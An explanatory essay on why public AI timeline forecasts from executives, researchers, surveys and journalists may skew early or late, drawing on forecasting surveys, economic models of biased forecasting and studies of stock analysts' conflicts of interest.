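# Incentives behind public AI timelines: who gains from early or late dates, and how much weight each speaker deserves

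## What a public AI timeline claims, and why the speaker matters

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually at or above that of people. Company executives, investors, campaigners, academics and officials give these estimates in interviews, reports and surveys. Governments use them to plan, investors to decide where to put money, and students to choose careers. The best-known milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches people at most mental work, though speakers define it differently. The next milestone, superintelligence, means AI well beyond human ability.

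The median date for AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US research organisation RAND. The median date is the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have happened. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, while other well-informed people give dates in the 2040s.

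Most of these speakers have a stake in the date they give. An early date can help a company raise money or help a campaigner argue for regulation, while a late date can calm a legislator or support a bet against AI shares. But two speakers who seem to contradict each other may be talking about different events, so readers need to check the wording of each claim before considering the speaker's motives.

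### The parts of a timeline statement

A complete timeline statement includes an event, a probability, a date and any condition the forecast depends on. Most public statements lack at least one of these.

Two statements made in early 2025 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, show how much small words matter in a forecast. The philosopher Toby Ord quotes both in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. In January Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A month later he expected AI amounting to a country of geniuses in a datacentre "possibly by 2026 or 2027", and "almost certainly no later than 2030". The second statement describes much the same event, but it weakens "most likely" to "possibly" and adds 2030 as a near-certain latest date. Quoting Amodei as predicting "2027" leaves out both his level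 of confidence and the later date.

"Most likely" can mean a chance above one half, or only that no other year is more likely, and the two meanings can give very different dates. Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. In the forecast Ord describes, Kokotajlo's single most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he put only a 27% chance on its arriving by then. His median was 2030. His 80% range, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of his probability, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. An interviewer could fairly summarize this forecast as "2028", "2030" or "somewhere between next year and the middle of the century", and can choose whichever suits the story.

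The phrase "could come as early as" gives only the earliest date in such a range. A speaker could use it whether they think the chance of arrival by that date is 40% or 2%.

### How much the event matters

The clearest evidence on this comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which the survey team calls high-level machine intelligence. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply (full automation of labour). Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

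The combined answers put a 50% chance on machines being able to do every task by 2047, and a 50% chance on their being able to do every job by 2116. Yet an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

Nobody has explained the 69-year gap, but Grace and colleagues note two differences in how they put the questions. They told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" only in the version about tasks. Before the version about jobs, they asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then asked respondents to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which may have brought to mind jobs that are especially hard to automate. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 editions. The 2023 figures are the newest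 we have. In 2025, the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which runs the survey, listed the results of a 2024 round as "coming soon", and the RAND review still relied on the 2023 edition in early 2026.

Forecasts of the same event also depend on how the question is asked. Half the respondents named the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance for set years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts must also use judgement when they fit a curve to each person's three answers and when they combine the curves. A date like 2116 depends heavily on the fitted curve because it is far beyond the years the second group was usually asked about.

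A speaker who prefers an early or late date can therefore choose a survey result that supports it. The same paper gives a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. It would be accurate to report either that researchers think AI could outdo people at every task as early as 2027 or that they do not expect machines to be able to do all jobs until the next century.

The term "AGI" is even less precise. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in use. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. Other definitions require AI to match a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities, to pursue complex goals without being told how, to do original science, to automate AI research itself, or to change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. On the ten-abilities test, the AI model GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor,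 GPT-5, scored 57%. Yet a February 2026 article in *Nature*, which Ord mentions, argued that the best current systems already count as AGI. The choice of definition can also have financial consequences, as it has in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

More technical terms have the same problem. Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence as machines outperforming human workers at every task. An older survey definition, quoted in the RAND review, requires only that machines "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses the same term for machines that are better than people at every *cognitive* task, which excludes plumbing and surgery.

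Sarma and colleagues also separate three stages that speakers conflate: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; then it goes into widely used products; then it measurably changes the economy or national security. After American factories first adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector, though software spreads faster than wiring. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different stages.

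### Three current statements in checkable form

In May 2026 the Axios column *Behind the Curtain* reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a 60% or greater chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Clark himself told Axios it was "more likely than not" that by then one could tell a system to make a better version of itself and it would do so "completely autonomously". "More likely than not" means any chance above 50%, so the two probabilities differ only slightly, but the events described may differ more. "Fully train" could mean that a model runs a training procedure people designed, whereas Clark went on to describe technology that generates the ideas for its own improvement, which people have always had to supply. The stricter reading fits the interview better. Under either reading, the event would take place inside a company. Anthropic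 has promised to publish detailed information on how AI speeds up its work, which would help, but the evidence for judging Clark's forecast would still come from his employer.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The term means roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The post also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. This is careful, and far more detailed than what most speakers offer, but it is still hard to score. "Likely" has no number attached, and a range of 35–65% covers both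 "probably not" and "probably", so a scorer would need a single figure from each author. The condition is fair, and stating it is better than leaving it out, but the same post calls for a pause in frontier AI development. If that campaign succeeds, the condition will not be met and the forecast cannot be scored as wrong.

The post also shows how quickly a quoted date becomes outdated. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the co-author with the earliest dates, had put a 50% chance on the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029. The group's biggest reason for changing its dates was an estimate by METR, which measures AI abilities, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate.

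Nine days later, the military news site Defense One published Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, under a headline that continued "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". The headline gives a date, but because it says "may", it won't be proved wrong if 2027 passes without superintelligence.

| Statement | Checkable form | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | At least a 60% chance that before 1 January 2029 an AI system, told only to build a better version of itself, designs and trains a model that beats it on tests fixed in advance, with no human ideas or code | An outside judge with access to company records |
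| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A chance above 50% that before 1 January 2028 some company would get better research from AI alone than from the world's best human researchers alone; void if developers deliberately slow down | An exact probability; a rule for which slowdowns count |
| Defense One headline, November 2026 | An unstated chance that before 1 January 2028 some AI system surpasses people by an unstated margin | The probability and the event |

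Careful institutions can also misstate a claim, with no obvious motive for doing so. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a regular survey of experts that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A critic pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) that the question had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will call it rapid. The institute then corrected the wording in the report and in its *Introducing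 LEAP*.

### Earlier and later dates

People who suspect a slant often say that a speaker "overstates" or "exaggerates" timelines, which can mean either that the speaker puts AI too far off or that the speaker puts it too near. "Aggressive" and "conservative" are hardly better, because they imply that one mistake is more respectable than the other. "Earlier" and "later" avoid the problem, as long as the comparison is clear. A date may be earlier than the speaker privately believes, earlier than the evidence supports, or earlier than other people's dates. Only the first involves dishonesty, and the third need not involve any error.

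### Four routes from a speaker's position to a statement

A speaker who benefits from an early date may give one without believing it. Most accusations of hype allege this kind of deliberate misstatement.

Motivated belief is harder to detect than lying. The speaker sincerely believes a date, partly because it is convenient. An executive who has built a career on AI arriving soon could pass a lie detector test and might well bet personal savings on the date. Evidence of sincerity therefore rules out lying but not motivated belief.

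Selection can skew public timelines even when everyone reports their views accurately. People who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to work on it or answer a survey about it, and journalists have more reason to quote a startling date than a dull one. Participants in the AI Futures Project's survey gave a median of 2030 for high-level machine intelligence, compared with 2047 among the researchers AI Impacts contacted individually. Who chose to take part probably explains some of that gap, but it can't explain all of it, because the first group answered later and was asked about a milestone that is easier to reach.

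The last route is silence or vagueness, which is the easiest to overlook because the speaker says nothing false. A speaker can withhold a date, or can say "may" and "as soon as" and never be wrong. Sarma and colleagues expect AI companies to be reluctant to share measurements of how far AI is automating their own research, because of competition and worries about regulators and reputation.

Showing that a speaker gains from a date does not show that any of the four has operated. Axios called the institute that Clark heads "a positioning play" for Anthropic, but added that this made the company's admission about self-improving AI no less real. Disagreement does not prove bias either. The RAND review finds that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts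 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported forecasts for an unusually exact milestone, when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions) said 2028, and the public said 2037.

### Why motives matter more here than in weather forecasting

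A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, from a gauge everyone accepts. After a few hundred such forecasts, anyone can check whether it rained on about 70% of those days. Once that record exists, it hardly matters who pays the forecaster.

AI timelines offer no such record. Unlike an election, the predicted event has no scheduled day, so a speaker whose date passes can name another. Forecasts also take a long time to resolve, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Even then, people may not agree that the event has happened. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside that hikers can see plainly from the valley, though once they are in the mist they cannot say at which step they entered it.

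AI forecasting has another difficulty that meteorology lacks. AI companies hold much of the best evidence, so some of the best-informed speakers are also among those with the most at stake. Ignoring everyone with an interest would mean ignoring much of what is known. The problem is smaller for precise, near-term forecasts, which readers can check within months. For example, the institute's panel also predicted the longest software task that AI would manage at 80% success by the end of 2026, and the median in every group was between 3 and 4 hours.

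The speakers fall into five groups. AI companies need capital and recruits, but must also consider regulators and courts. Investors, including short sellers, who profit when shares fall, hold positions that pay off if AI arrives soon or if it does not, and chip makers belong in this group too. Safety organisations and their funders want action before AI arrives, and lose trust if a predicted date passes uneventfully. Academics and professional sceptics have reputations, grants and audiences tied to views they have already published. Governments may want to convey urgency when they ask for budgets but also to reassure voters.

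To judge any speaker's statement, a reader can first write it out as an event, a probability, a date and a condition, leaving blank whatever the speaker didn't supply. The reader then lists what the speaker gains or loses from an earlier date and from a later one, since these incentives often conflict. The harder step is to check whether the incentives changed the statement, for instance by seeing whether the speaker tells investors and regulators the same thing, or has made a real sacrifice that would make no sense without the belief. Next, the reader checks any past predictions that have fallen due. Finally, the reader asks how much more likely the speaker would be to make the statement if it were true than if it were false, and adjusts their own estimate by that much.

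## How rewards and selection bend a forecast

Economists have studied slanted forecasts for decades, mostly in finance, where they can compare thousands of predictions with outcomes. They have found that pay, reputation and impatience can all lead forecasters to publish something other than what they believe. Public AI timelines can also skew early even if everyone gives the date they believe, because of who goes into AI research and whom reporters call.

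### What a listener can learn when the slant is known

Adding a fixed number of years to a slanted forecast stops working once the speaker anticipates the correction. Suppose an AI executive believes AGI is ten years away but wants investors to act as if it were eight. The executive will say "eight" to investors who trust the forecast, "six" to those who add two years, and "four" to those who add four. As each side adjusts to the other, investors can soon learn nothing from the exact number.

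In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information a biased sender conveys through cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no direct penalty for being false. In their model, a well-informed sender speaks to a receiver who knows the direction and size of the sender's bias and then makes a decision that affects them both. When neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the sender in effect reveals only which of a few intervals contains the truth.

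As an invented example, suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, a company knows the date, and investors act on their average estimate. The company wants them to act as though the date were two years earlier than it is. The most it can credibly tell them is "soon" or "late", with the dividing line at 14 years. Investors who hear "soon" expect AGI in 7 years, the middle of the first interval, and those who hear "late" expect it in 17. The line falls at 14 because a company that knows AGI is 14 years away wants investors to believe 12, which is equally far from 7 and 17. The company prefers to say "soon" if AGI is less than 14 years away and "late" if it is further off, so it has no reason to lie.

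A company that wanted to shift the date by only six months could convey which of up to four intervals it falls in, but a company that wanted to shift it by five years or more could convey nothing. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024), a speaker can reveal everything if their interests match the listener's and nothing if their interests are exactly opposed.

In the example, "soon" covers 14 years and "late" covers only six, so the listener learns more when a speaker with a slant toward "soon" says "late". This is one reason to pay attention when a company that profits from early dates gives a late one.

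The model assumes a speaker who knows the date, which nobody does, and a listener who knows the exact size of the slant, which is rare. It also leaves out any later punishment for a false statement. Its practical lesson is that we may learn very little about AI when an interested speaker moves from "2030" to "2028", even if a vaguer forecast from the same person, such as "probably within ten years", is informative.

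### Why forecasters crowd together or stand apart

Many forecasters care more about looking clever than about what listeners do. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compared two versions of this motive and found that they push forecasts in opposite directions.

In the first, observers judge a forecaster's talent by comparing the forecast with the outcome. Suppose most people expect AGI around 2035, but new evidence leads a researcher to expect it in 2030. A forecaster who makes an unusual forecast that fails seems to have had bad information. If observers take forecasts at face value, the researcher therefore does better by saying 2032. Once observers allow for this shift toward the consensus, forecasters stop making it, but their forecasts are then less precise than their knowledge would allow.

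In the second version, forecasters compete in a contest with one prize. A forecaster who gives the same correct answer as fifty others gains little, so contestants exaggerate how much their forecasts differ.

Stock analysts show signs of the first motive. Kubik, Solomon and Hong (1998), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that older analysts made forecasts further from the consensus than younger ones, who have more of their careers to lose. A junior employee at an AI company where everyone says 2028 may feel similar pressure, as may a graduate student in a department where everyone says 2060. Agreement among ten colleagues is therefore weaker evidence for a date than agreement among ten people who reached it separately.

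The pressure may be weaker for AI than for company earnings. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, describes a laboratory experiment in which people rewarded for seeming well informed reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, and the date of AGI is very uncertain. But the evaluators in that experiment could check each report against the actual outcome, and people judging AGI forecasts can't do that yet.

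The contest motive can make forecasts differ even among people who believe the same thing. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) modeled forecasters who have identical information and whose employers reward both accuracy and publicity. Those who name the correct value split the publicity. Forecasters rewarded only for accuracy all give the same forecast, while those rewarded only for publicity spread out until the share naming each value matches the probability they all privately assign to it.

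Suppose 100 forecasters all put a 40% chance on AGI arriving in 2030 and a 10% chance on 2027. If 80 of them name 2030 and five name 2027, each person who names 2030 has a 40% chance of winning an eightieth of the prize, which is worth 0.5% of the prize on average. Each person who names 2027 has a 10% chance of winning a fifth, which is worth 2%. People switch until the two years pay equally, which happens when 40 name 2030 and ten name 2027. A reporter who called all 100 would then find ten people who seem to expect AGI in 2027, though all of them think 2030 is more likely.

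To test the idea, Laster and colleagues used 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth that 129 organisations gave to a newsletter between 1976 and 1995. They expected independent consultants, who depend on publicity, to stray furthest from the consensus, and industrial companies, which use forecasts for their own planning, to stay closest. On average, the consultants' forecasts differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points and the industrial companies' by 0.37. The average forecast was also more accurate than all but one of the 38 organisations with long enough records to compare.

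Consultants might differ from corporate economists in temperament or method as well as in rewards. But if publicity is the cause, it scattered the forecasts in both directions. A person can get attention for an AI forecast by saying "next year" or "never", so a lean toward early dates must have another cause.

### When the employer prefers one answer

An employer's stake in the outcome can bias a forecast in a particular direction. Laster and colleagues describe earlier work by the economist Takatoshi Ito, who found that exchange-rate forecasters leaned toward outcomes that would help their employers. He called this "wishful expectations" and did not settle whether the forecasters were shading their numbers or fooling themselves. Laster's team looked for the same pattern in growth forecasts and found almost none. They point out that Ito could separate importers from exporters, who plainly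 gain from opposite currency movements, whereas most of the employers in their own study had no such clear stake in growth.

Stock analysts' employers do have a clear stake in the forecasts. An analyst at a brokerage house forecasts companies' profits and advises clients which shares to buy. The house earns commissions when clients trade and may also earn large fees by selling new shares for those companies, and an optimistic analyst helps it earn both.

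In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) tested whether brokerage houses reward optimism, using profit forecasts by 12,336 analysts at 619 houses between 1983 and 2000. The data did not include pay, so they tracked moves between the ten most prestigious houses and the rest. The least accurate analysts were about 62% more likely than others to move down from the top ten, and the most accurate were about 52% more likely to move up. But among analysts of similar accuracy, those whose forecasts most often exceeded the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down.

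In a typical year fewer than 3% of experienced analysts at lesser houses moved up, so the optimists' 90% advantage came to only about two and a half percentage points. Over a career, that could still be enough to affect who ends up with the largest audience.

Hong and Kubik found that accuracy mattered less to analysts' careers when they covered companies whose shares their brokerage had helped to sell. Accuracy also mattered less during the boom of 1996–2000 than in the preceding decade, and there was somewhat weaker evidence that optimism mattered more during the boom. This is a reason for caution when reading AI forecasts during an investment boom, although one episode in one industry can't establish a rule.

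Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, looked at whether analysts with a conflict of interest gave worse advice. They followed 391 companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. American rules at the time barred the lead underwriter, the bank leading such a sale, from commenting on the shares' value for 25 days. In the month after this quiet period, lead underwriters' analysts issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other firms.

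Over the two years after the first sale, shares that underwriters recommended returned more than 50 percentage points less, adjusted for company size, than shares that outsiders recommended. If underwriters had chosen their favourites using better knowledge from inspecting the companies' books, those shares should have done better. Poor judgment alone doesn't explain the gap either, because at 12 of the 14 brokers that Michaely and Womack compared, recommendations of non-clients outperformed recommendations of clients.

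Share prices rose 2.7% when an underwriter recommended a stock and 4.4% when an outsider did. Investors therefore discounted the underwriters' advice, but by far too little. Readers who think they have already allowed for a speaker's motives may also be discounting too little.

These figures don't show whether the analysts were lying. A company may choose the bank whose analyst sincerely admires it most, and that analyst will tend to be too optimistic. Analysts' silence about bad news also contributed to the bias. Michaely and Womack quote a Morgan Stanley memo setting out a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

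A change in the rules provides better evidence of cause. In 2003, American regulators reached a settlement with several large banks over conflicts of interest in their research. Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017), in *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias*, found that the slant toward clients then fell substantially at those banks but persisted at others.

Companies publish their profits every quarter, so a stock analyst who is always too optimistic soon has a record of missed forecasts. Optimistic analysts were still rewarded. Someone predicting AGI has no such regular check, and may get an employer's approval a decade before the forecast can be tested.

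### The reward for being right early

Even a forecaster with no employer to please can gain from giving early dates. Suppose a forecasting contest asks whether AI will pass some test by the end of 2035, and awards points as soon as the answer is known. A correct "yes" could earn points next year, while a correct "no" can earn nothing until the deadline. People generally prefer rewards sooner, so they have a reason to lean toward "yes".

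Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, turned this into a formula. Let p be the true probability of the event, q the part of that probability that falls early, and r the extra value the forecaster puts on an early reward, so that r = 1 makes an early reward worth twice a late one. The forecaster reports a probability G, and the contest penalises the square of the error: (1 − G)² if the event happens and G² if it does not. Honest reporting would minimise the expected penalty if every outcome counted equally. But the forecaster gives early outcomes extra weight, and so minimises

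(1 − p)G² + (p + qr)(1 − G)²

The report that does this is

G = (p + qr) / (1 + qr)

If an event has a 30% chance of happening, including a 10% chance of happening early (q = 0.1), and r = 1, the best report is (0.3 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.1), or about 36%. The forecaster gains by reporting six points more than the honest 30%. If early rewards have no extra value, or the event cannot happen early, qr is zero and the best report is the true probability.

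The same logic applies to dates. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive within 20 years, with every date equally likely, so the true median is ten years away. By Hoga and Lehmann's method, a forecaster who discounts future rewards at 5% a year does best by reporting a median of about 7.6 years, and one who discounts at 10% does best by reporting about 5.7 years.

To see whether real people behave this way, they studied Metaculus, a forecasting website that awards reputation points soon after a question is settled. They sorted its yes-or-no questions by hand and used 775 whose answers would come on a scheduled date, such as election results, and 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. Using 215,581 forecasts by 202 people, they compared each person's forecasts on the two kinds of question, weighting the data so that both kinds had a similar mix of topics.

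On scheduled questions, the forecasters were nearly accurate, giving an average forecast of 32.9% to events that happened 30% of the time. They gave equally common unscheduled events an average of 36.4%. The gap was wider for more likely events. Where the true frequency was 70%, forecasts averaged about 70% on scheduled questions and 79% on unscheduled ones.

People may overestimate change whatever the points system, and Hoga and Lehmann concede that they cannot fully separate this bias from impatience. A useful check comes from a further 197 questions on events that could be ruled out early but not confirmed early, such as a particular team winning a tournament. An impatient forecaster should lean toward "no" on these questions, and forecasts did tend to be lower than on scheduled questions. But the pattern was less clear, and most of these questions were about sport.

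This study does not justify taking 3.5 or 9 points off an AI forecast. Half its forecasts covered 118 days or less, and only 2–3% were about AI. Hoga and Lehmann do not expect the effect to be the same size in other settings. They suspect that impatience matters more over longer periods, but most of Metaculus's long-range questions had not been settled when they collected their data.

The incentive also depends on how a speaker words the prediction. Someone who says "AGI by 2050" could be proved right at any time but can't be proved wrong for 24 years, which is the imbalance in the formula. "AGI by the end of 2027" could be proved wrong within 13 months, so an impatient speaker has much less reason to exaggerate it. Respondents to an anonymous survey have little personal credit to gain either way.

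Outside contests, forecasters can be rewarded with attention instead of points. Hoga and Lehmann give the example of a public intellectual who looks insightful as soon as a prediction they made on social media comes true, though nobody kept score. They also describe what Sebastian Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma. After a disaster, people look for those who predicted it, so someone who always predicts disaster can seem more skilled than a careful forecaster. As a remedy, Hoga and Lehmann favour asking whether an event will happen by a fixed date and withholding all credit until then.

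### Who enters the field and who gets heard

Imagine 100 equally well-informed researchers, of whom 20 expect AGI by 2028 and 80 expect it later. If those 20 are four times as likely as the others to write an article or take a reporter's call, half the forecasts that reach the public will be for 2028 or sooner. The public record will be badly slanted toward early dates even if every researcher is honest.

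Career choice can slant forecasts. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who already expect rapid progress are more likely to go into AI, and that those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on AGI. Their forecasts reflect the optimism they arrived with as well as what they have learned. In the MIRI dataset, a collection of public predictions named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the median AGI researcher gave a date about two decades earlier than the median researcher elsewhere in AI.

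The two-decade gap is best read as an upper limit on this selection effect. AGI researchers might give earlier dates because they know more, which AI Impacts concedes is hard to rule out, or partly because of wishful thinking. The sample is also small, with only 13 statements by AGI researchers and 16 by other AI researchers from 2000 onwards.

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* covers another source of bias, which is that some predictions are more likely to be published than others. Someone who expects AI to transform society in ten years has a more urgent reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. People also tend to state views they think others don't hold, which favours both very early and very late dates.

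Record-keeping can add to the slant. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for human in conversation. The MIRI dataset listed Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction and left out Kapor's. Such omissions are harder to see when ten authors write books about life in 2050, because those who expect AI by then will describe it, while those who don't may never mention it.

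Surveys should suffer less from this, since respondents usually agree to take part before they see the questions and don't need a striking opinion to do so. AI Impacts therefore compared surveys with voluntary public statements and found that the median statement was less than a decade earlier, which it calls a very rough estimate. Adding this difference to the two decades would be a mistake, because AI Impacts expects early dates in print partly because of the enthusiasm of people who enter the field.

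Both estimates rest on predictions made before ChatGPT, when many forecasters expected human-level AI to be several decades away, so it would make no sense to subtract two decades of bias from a forecast made in 2026.

Newer comparisons between groups give mixed evidence. The gap between the AI Futures Project's survey and the AI Impacts survey fits, at least in part, the idea that enthusiasts volunteer to answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 results on day-long software tasks fit less well. Experts gave an earlier median than the public, but superforecasters, whose track records are mostly in politics and economics, gave the earliest. If early dates came mainly from optimism that people already had when they entered the field, the superforecasters should have given a later median than the experts.

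Journalists then choose among the people willing to speak. Laster and colleagues describe how the business press treated economic forecasters in the 1990s. *Business Week* published a write-up and photograph of the economist with the most accurate forecast for the previous year, and the *Wall Street Journal* gave the winner of its own survey a separate article. Reporters had good reason not to publicize the worst forecasters, because the surveys relied on firms volunteering their forecasts. A forecaster could therefore become famous for one lucky extreme forecast and lose little from a wrong one.

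Laster and colleagues also mention, but did not test, a simpler possibility they call the Rolodex hypothesis, after the rotating card files in which reporters kept phone numbers. A journalist who wants a range of views needs someone who is always gloomy and someone who is always cheerful. A forecaster who becomes known for one of these positions gets the calls, whether or not the predictions come true. The hypothesis may fit AI better than their own model, in which a forecaster has to be right at least occasionally.

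The Rolodex effect alone would over-represent both early and late dates, making experts look more divided than they are. Coverage would lean toward early dates only if editors preferred them. AI Impacts plausibly suggests that they would, because publishers want claims that concern readers, and a nearby danger concerns readers more than a distant one. Defense One's "as soon as next year" headline was certainly more arresting than a median forecast would have been. A proper test would compare the dates reporters print with those they would have heard if they had called every expert they could.

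## Why AI companies give early dates

Executives at AI companies can attract investors, customers and researchers by saying that AGI is close, and can push governments toward policies their companies want. It is hard to show that these incentives have changed the dates executives give, because a company that sincerely expected AGI soon would say much the same thing.

### Capital for computing

AI companies pay for chips and data centres years before they can sell the results, and investors value income less the later it arrives. Suppose AGI would earn a company $1 trillion and investors want a return of 15% a year. If they expect AGI in three years, that income is worth about $660 billion to them today. If they expect it in 15 years, it is worth about $120 billion. The later date removes four-fifths of the value, even if nobody changes their mind about what AGI could do.

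OpenAI concluded in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing. That July its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email that AGI could probably "be built with less than $10B in hardware". OpenAI published the email during its legal dispute with Elon Musk, another co-founder. A low cost estimate can reassure a backer much as an early date can. By December 2024 OpenAI was pushing for data centres that could cost at least $100 billion, according to Data Center Dynamics. Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted that the founders had not foreseen how much capital they would need.

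The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that companies keep this money coming by always presenting AGI as close. In its view, the promise also protects the largest companies, because investors who believe that more computing power leads to AGI will back whoever already has the most. Companies clearly have this incentive, but they would also be trying to raise enormous sums if they believed their own forecasts.

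### Customers and staff

In early 2026, Microsoft's AI chief predicted that AI would automate all white-collar work within 18 months, according to a Fortune headline that ran beside Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026). Microsoft sells AI tools to offices, and a manager who believes the forecast has a reason to buy them now. Headlines often overstate the interviews behind them, but this forecast can be checked in the second half of 2027.

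Early dates may also help with hiring. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year and rivals offering Anthropic's top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay. A researcher choosing between such offers may care whether the work will matter in three years or thirty. An early date also makes any shares included in the pay look more valuable.

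The best documentary evidence that recruitment has shaped an AI company's public position is an email Sutskever sent on 2 January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch. He was discussing whether publishing everything might help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe AI. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". The email came out through the Musk litigation, and Internal Tech Emails reproduces the full text. When OpenAI quoted the email in the body of a public reply to Musk, it cut the sentence off just before the remark about recruitment.

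Sutskever was writing about openness, not dates. His email shows OpenAI's leaders keeping up a public position partly because it attracted researchers, while expecting to drop it later. We know of no similar published email about dates. Early dates can also drive staff away, as some resignations over safety suggest, so recruitment is a plausible but unproven motive for giving them.

### Influence over policy

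A government has more reason to act this year if AGI is two years away than if it is twenty. In February 2025, Anthropic responded to an AI summit in Paris by warning that "time is short" and that democracies needed to keep their lead. To support this, it forecast AI comparable to a "country of geniuses" by 2026 or 2027. In January 2026, according to Semafor, Amodei again said that powerful AI could be two years away and called for controls on chip exports to China.

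The argument for export controls depends heavily on when AGI arrives. A two-year delay for Chinese developers could decide who reaches AGI first if it is close, but would matter far less if it is decades away. Controls also hold back a competitor. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models in early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones able to build models at or near the frontier. He had already written that DeepSeek's releases made export controls even more important. His commercial interest and his stated concern for democracy both favour controls, so we cannot tell from his support which one drives him.

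Critics also charge that talk of AGI distracts governments from harms that AI already causes. The AI Now Institute cites Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who in 2025 dismissed concerns about the climate impact of data centres. He argued that people were not organised to solve climate change anyway, so AI offered the best chance of solving it.

*AGI Hype*, an online post, turns this charge into a comparison of four outcomes. If AGI arrives, the effect on today's companies is unclear whatever policy governments choose. If it doesn't, rules aimed at present-day AI would limit the companies' power, while rules aimed at AGI would let them profit from ordinary products with little oversight of copyright, transparency or market power. The companies therefore do best if policy focuses on AGI.

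That conclusion holds only if rules written for AGI place few demands on existing products. According to the post, they will place few, because governments that see AGI as a strategic asset will prioritize the race with China over safety. But in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests of whether AI models could assist cyberattacks, help make biological weapons, escape human control or automate AI research. Tests like these would apply to products already on sale.

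Strict rules can still help a company if its rivals find them harder to meet. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics of the June proposals would accuse Anthropic of wanting to lock in its dominance. Amodei had presented the proposals in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that contrasts the speed of AI with the slowness of political institutions. Karpf argues that Amodei wants the government to make everyone do the testing that Anthropic already does, which would cost Anthropic little.

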